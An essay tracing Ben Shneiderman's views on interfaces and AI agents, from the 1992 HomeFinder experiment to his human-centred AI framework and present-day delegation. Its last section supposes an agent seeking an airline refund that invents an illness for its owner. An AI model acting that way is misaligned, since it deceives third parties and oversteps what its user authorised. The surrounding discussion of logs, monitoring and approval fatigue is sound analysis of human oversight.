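| Describe where cheap and expensive houses are | 125.3 | 227.9 | 193.4 |
| Find two bargains with many bedrooms | 58.8 | 189.9 | 135.8 |

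Students gave the HomeFinder 110 points out of 140 for satisfaction, compared with 84 for paper and 68 for Q&A. Williamson and Shneiderman wrote that dynamic queries were significantly faster for all but one task. But paper was fastest for the simplest task, and the differences on the neighbourhood question were not significant. Two years later, in *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking*, Shneiderman (1994) claimed a significant advantage over both alternatives for only the three hardest tasks, which fits the figures better.

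Students using Q&A had trouble with wording. Some typed "cheaper house" when they meant "cheapest house", and Q&A listed every house below the average price. Others asked for "more than 5 bedrooms" when they wanted five or more. Students also made many typing mistakes and had to retype the whole question to correct one. Q&A displayed its interpretation of each question under the words "Shall I do the following?", but students were often unsure whether they had asked the right thing, and Williamson and Shneiderman saw them miss correct answers. One student asked, "What the hell does this thing want, anyway?" Yet Q&A would have answered nine of the fifteen task questions correctly if students had typed them word for word.

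A difference as large as 59 seconds against 190 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 18 people. But the experiment compared two whole programs, so it could not isolate the effect of using sliders instead of English. The HomeFinder displayed its results on a map, while Q&A produced a text list, which made it harder to see where the expensive houses were. Williamson had also built the sliders for this particular database. A fairer comparison would have used a program that accepted questions in English and displayed the answers on the same map.

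In another experiment, which Shneiderman described in 1994, eighteen chemistry students explored the periodic table with sliders or by filling in a form. One version of the form also displayed its results graphically. The students were much faster with the sliders, which suggests that sliders help even when the alternative has a graphical display, but the experiment did not include questions in ordinary language.

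Williamson and Shneiderman acknowledged that it was hard to compare such different programs, and they called for further studies with other people and databases. They also listed drawbacks of dynamic queries. Each database needed custom programming, sliders were little use for text, and people could not easily exclude things or combine alternatives. In the January article, Shneiderman left out these drawbacks and reported only that the HomeFinder was more effective than Q&A. The experiment is good evidence that students in 1992 could search for homes more easily with the HomeFinder than with Q&A, but poor evidence about later software that can cope with typing mistakes and work out that "cheaper" means "cheapest".

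### The forecasts since 1993

Shneiderman often conflated the claim that few people would use a technology with the claim that it served people badly. His forecasts about use have mostly been wrong. Hundreds of millions of people now type requests to chatbots in ordinary language. They also use chatbots to translate texts and write reports. In 1993 he had called software for translation and report writing interesting but "different from natural-language interaction".

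Shneiderman's complaint that natural language is clumsy and slow still holds for some tasks. Someone who wants to lower a price limit and see which homes disappear can do it faster with a slider than by typing a sentence, and property websites still offer maps with price filters. But his experiment compared ways of searching a small table, and people also use chatbots for work that direct manipulation cannot do, such as summarising a lease or explaining one of its clauses.

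By 1998 he was even more confident about speech. When Shook told him that Bill Gates expected talking computers to be the next big thing, Shneiderman accepted that speech would be useful for dictation and on the telephone. But he did not think it would "ever become widely used", and he offered to bet 1 per cent of his net worth against 1 per cent of Gates's. The interview includes no date or method for settling the bet. Shneiderman would have lost on any ordinary reading, since people now routinely talk to their phones, cars and home speakers.

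He made the bet because he thought speech was "pitifully slow compared to a visual display" and interfered with problem-solving. That can be true even if many people use speech. A cook may talk to a smart speaker because her hands are busy, but she would probably still rather see a list of twenty flights than hear it read out. Shneiderman was more accurate when he predicted in the same interview that by 2010 people would have thin, wireless touch-screen computers without keyboards. Apple released the iPad that year, although it cost $499 and he had hoped for $100.

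Adaptive software has succeeded mainly in choosing content. Menus and toolbars still tend to stay in place, as Shneiderman wanted. But companies now choose which videos, products and posts to show each person based on what they infer about that person, and phone keyboards suggest the next word. In 1993 he expected people to specify how to filter their e-mail. They can, but they also rely on spam filters that learn from examples.

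Wide use of adaptive software does not show that it is good for people, because someone who cannot turn off a news feed's ranking counts as a user whether or not they would have chosen it.

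## The 1995 column on agents and Shneiderman's later positions on AI

In January 1995 Shneiderman published a three-page column on software that acts for people, *Looking for the bright side of user interface agents* (1995). The title suggests a sceptic trying to be fair. Free copies are hard to find, but two other texts from the period make clear what the dispute over agents was about and where he stood: the joint abstract for a panel at the 1995 CHI conference, where he appeared with Clifford Nass, and his January 1997 paper on comprehensible, predictable and controllable interfaces.

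In the 1997 paper, Shneiderman wrote that promoters of agents hoped the software would work out what users wanted or act on a vague statement of their goals, and would handle new situations with little guidance. He was sceptical that "user intentions are so easily determined".

### Six things an agent might do

The panel abstract, by Streeter, Keisler and colleagues (1995), lists six behaviours that a designer might include or leave out:

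1. presenting itself as human
2. adapting to the user
3. accepting a vaguely stated goal
4. giving the user just what they need
5. working while the user sleeps
6. working in places where the user is not present

The abstract does not identify which panellist held which view, but Shneiderman often used the sceptics' examples of talking cars and talking bank machines.

In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson distinguished the agent metaphor from adaptive functionality. He argued that the two cause separate problems and gave an example of each. In his terms, a human manner belongs to the metaphor, while the other five behaviours concern what the program does.

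His example of the metaphor was an encyclopedia of early American history in which "guides", such as a preacher, an inventor and a settler woman, suggested articles. The guides were only icons with a role, but the high school students who tested them attributed feelings and motives to them. One student got angry when the preacher suggested an article for no reason she could see, and felt that he had betrayed her. When a bug made a guide disappear, another student concluded that the guide was angry and asked whether taking his next suggestion would bring him back. These reactions are good support for Shneiderman's dislike of characters, because the characters led students to false explanations that would not have helped them use the encyclopedia.

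Erickson's other example, a news database called DowQuest, showed that an agent can be unpredictable even without a character or face. People typed a question in plain English, and DowQuest ignored the common words, searched for the rest and listed 16 articles. A question about an Alaskan volcano produced several good articles, but the first on the list was about a bill to limit the Interior Department. Some people decided after one such list that DowQuest was no good and never used it again. Others picked a good article and asked for more like it. DowQuest put that same article at the top of the new list, because an article resembles itself most closely, and some people thought it had found nothing else.

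Shneiderman still objected to adaptation. He added that a surprising change makes people stop to work out what happened, and that they may not know how to reverse it. Erickson, who was more hopeful about agents, explained why an "undo" command does not solve this. Undo works when people start every action themselves. If a physics tutor silently switches from equations to diagrams, a student who wants the equations back does not know which action to undo, or even that the tutor made a decision about her.

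The 1997 paper is less direct about software that gives people just what they need. Shneiderman's answer was to display more and let people narrow it down themselves. He considered a screen with 40 to 60 icons modest, since the displays of the time could show 4,000 to 6,000 small symbols. His laboratory's FilmFinder worked like the HomeFinder, showing films as coloured rectangles placed by year and popularity. This lets people see what they are excluding, which they could not do if the software gave them only three recommendations. The method needs data that can be plotted on a chart, though, so it would not suit most of a day's e-mail.

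Shneiderman was bothered by software that had to infer the user's goal. His objections hardly apply to software merely because it works overnight or at a distance. For example, he approved of scheduling software that runs a process at set times or when another process triggers it. He had doubts about "knowbots" that would search the web for a cheap trip to Hawaii, but a search for any fare below $400 between two dates requires much less guessing than a request to "find me a nice holiday."

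In 1997, Shneiderman acknowledged some merits in the other side's work, and these may be close to the bright side he was looking for in 1995. He granted that a few adaptive training and help systems had succeeded after long study and careful refinement. He also wrote that a program's inferences can become predictable and useful in a narrow domain, although people quickly stop trusting it if it is occasionally wrong. He admired the computer that controls a car engine, which uses complex algorithms to adapt to temperature and air pressure while the driver turns the key the same way every time.

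### Control panels and macros

Shneiderman proposed a better control panel, on which people set their own preferences, as an alternative to an agent that learns them. HyperCard, for example, let people choose their own level, from browsing to writing scripts, and many were content to stay at browsing.

For repetitive work, Shneiderman wanted people to record macros, which are sequences of actions that the computer can replay. A car radio has a simple version, in which the driver tunes to a station and holds down a button, and from then on the button returns to that station. Several word processors could record a series of commands. Shneiderman wanted to extend this to the whole interface. He said this would require conditions and loops, access to the user's files and other data, easy editing, a simple way to start the macro, and low risk, meaning that people could stop a macro halfway, run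 part of it and undo any damage.

Agents were attractive for jobs that require judgment, such as answering the routine letters in a pile and setting aside the rest. A macro can put the date in front of 200 file names, but it can't sort the letters, because nobody can record the judgment of which ones are routine as a series of mouse movements.

One of Shneiderman's examples also counts against control panels. He cited video recorder owners who did not believe they could program their machines to record a future show as evidence that people avoid complex, unpredictable machines. But a recorder's timer does only what its owner sets it to do. In *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), the debate that closed this early period, Pattie Maes used the recorder's blinking clock to argue that people needed to delegate, and the example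 fits her argument better than his.

Shneiderman's most lasting complaint in 1997 was that "agent advocates usually avoid discussing responsibility". He wrote that their designs rarely let people monitor an agent and that advocates gave little attention to telling users what it had inferred about them. This was unfair to some of them. Erickson made understanding and control the centre of his chapter, and he cited Malone, Grant and Lai, who wanted agents to be "glass boxes, not black boxes", with rules that users could read and change. Erickson doubted that this would help with DowQuest, whose statistics were too complicated to explain. Even when users can see what an agent did, it may be unclear who is responsible if it books the wrong flight. Maes expected people to stop "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes", but in her statement for the debate she did not say who would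 take it instead.

### Responsibility for autonomous systems

Shneiderman still rejected autonomy outright in 2001. Slides adapted from his talk *The Eyes Have It* (2001) list his design goals, including predictability, control and responsibility, and then what interfaces should not be: "Adaptive, autonomous & anthropomorphic".

By 2007, Shneiderman accepted that some machines have to act without waiting for a person. In a magazine column that year, he cited pacemakers and car airbags, which must react faster than a person can, and planetary explorers, which people can control only now and then. He therefore discussed the obligations that designers of such machines have to the people responsible for them.

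Airbags were his main example. He cited estimates that in their early years they saved 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States but may also have killed 25 to 50 children a year by inflating in low-speed crashes. The designers had assumed wrongly about who would be sitting in front of the bag. Once they knew, they improved the airbags and let drivers change the settings when a child was in the passenger seat.

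He asked that every autonomous system let operators monitor what it is doing, let them intervene, and keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that people can find the cause of a failure. He reminded designers and operators that they are legally and financially liable for these systems, whatever the systems are called. This answered his 1997 question more fully than he had at the time, when he mostly blamed agent designers for not asking it. He also wrote in the column that it is usually desirable to preserve human control while increasing automation, an early version of his later programme.

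### High automation and high human control

In March 2020 Shneiderman turned this remark into a framework in the paper *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy*. Engineers had often placed automation on a single scale, where more automation meant less human control. He proposed separate scales for automation and human control, so that a designer could aim for high levels of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this separation his key insight.

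He illustrated it with four ways to give a hospital patient pain medicine:

| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A drip supplies a fixed amount regularly | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose; a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes and a limit on the total prevent an overdose |
| **Much automation** | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors | The patient squeezes a trigger; software chooses a dose to suit the patient and the disease and explains any limit; a control centre monitors hundreds of devices |

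The last design is probably the safest, but it doesn't seem to give the patient more control than the simple trigger, since the software now decides how much medicine a squeeze delivers. The additional control belongs to the hospital staff who watch the devices and review their records. The person in control was the user in 1993, but in 2020 Shneiderman's "human control" also covered operators, managers and outside inspectors, whose wishes may differ from the user's.

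He had also come to think that people can have too much control. He approved of oven doors that stay locked above 600°F and ignition locks that test a driver's breath for alcohol. A driver with an ignition lock knows exactly what the car will do but does not decide whether it starts.

Other parts of the framework are much older. The paper's design principles repeat much of his definition of direct manipulation, but add progress indicators and completion reports. People need these when a machine works by itself, whereas someone who drags a file to the trash sees it disappear. His favourite example, the phone camera, also resembles the car engine of 1997. The camera sets the focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, but the photographer sees the picture first and can touch the screen to refocus if the camera has focused on a bush in front of a friend.

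Shneiderman acknowledged that the field still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, people can give the same product almost any rating. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of ways for people and AI to work together, classifies a word processor with a spelling checker as having low human control, although the writer chooses every word and can ignore the checker. "High human control" could also become a compliment for any automation that people have got used to. AI researchers similarly complain of "disappearing AI", meaning that people stop thinking of a technique as AI once it works.

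His attitude to the field became friendlier. In 1989 he had dismissed intelligent interfaces as a fantasy, but in April 2021 he gave a three-hour tutorial at the ACM's conference on intelligent user interfaces. HCIL's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* describes the tutorial as offering "a new synthesis" of AI algorithms and human-centred thinking. When *The New York Times* profiled him in May 2020, he told the University of Maryland that the article presented his position well but made him out to be a critic of AI, while he preferred "to take positive positions with fresh visions".

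### Machines as partners

Shneiderman remained critical of machines that imitate people. His slides (Shneiderman, 2021) cite another of his 2020 papers, *Design lessons from AI's two grand goals*, whose subtitle names the goals as human emulation and useful applications. The contrast recalls his 1993 argument, drawing on Lewis Mumford, that technologies improve once designers stop copying living things. He also continued to worry about labels. In the March 2020 paper he objected to Tesla's name "Autopilot" because he thought it overstated what the system can do and might encourage drivers to pay less attention. This is a better example than the newspaper headlines he collected for the 1993 article, because the name could plausibly cause a crash.

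In *Human Centered AI* (2021), an essay for general readers, Shneiderman denied that autonomous machines could surpass or replace "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". He considered pictures of a human hand shaking a robot's hand archaic. His claims about intelligence and responsibility need separate answers. Software already exceeds people at many tasks that would count as intelligent if a person did them, so the claim about intelligence holds only if the definition includes something more, such as feeling. The claim about responsibility is stronger, because nobody can fine or imprison software, however capable it becomes, so someone else has to answer for the harm it does.

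The essay also extended his concern to people who don't use the software themselves. He warned of hidden biases in algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or parole. Sliders and an undo button would help the parole board that uses such a program, but not the prisoner. This is a good reason for the outside oversight he added to his proposals. His work of the 1990s, which was about users, had no equivalent.

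In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman proposed that designers think of machines as "tele-bots", which a person operates from a distance, instead of as "teammates". The word fits a bomb-disposal robot, whose operator steers it using a camera. It fits less well for a program that plans and books a trip overnight, because nobody directs the program while it works.

### Delegation to present-day agents

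Companies now sell software that does much of what the 1995 panel listed, and Shneiderman's doubt about vague goals is now much less convincing. Language models can usually tell what somebody means by "the old draft of my letter to the bank", and can open the files to check, which no program of the 1990s could do reliably. Many people also have chores they would rather not master, such as filling in an airline's refund form, and may get no feeling of accomplishment from doing them.

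A program may also interpret a request correctly and still do something nobody asked for, which may be a more serious problem than the misunderstandings Shneiderman expected. For example, an agent told to get the airline refund might invent an illness for its owner because that gets the money sooner. A recorded macro cannot do this because it contains only the steps its owner put there.

Shneiderman wanted people to be able to undo whatever a program did. This is particularly difficult with personal agents, because nobody can unsend an e-mail to an employer, and a shop may refuse to take back a purchase. The agent could ask before each such step, but in 1997 Shneiderman conceded that such questions interrupt and annoy people, and in 2020 he listed the difficulty of staying vigilant among the problems he had not solved. A person who approves forty actions a day will probably stop reading the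 requests, and will then no longer really control what the agent does.

If an agent booked a flight for the wrong month, the logs Shneiderman asked for in 2007 could help. A record of the request and each step would let the customer and the company see whether the customer gave the wrong date or the agent misread it. The record would not settle who should pay if the request was only "get me to Lisbon in the spring" and the agent chose a week when the customer had to work.
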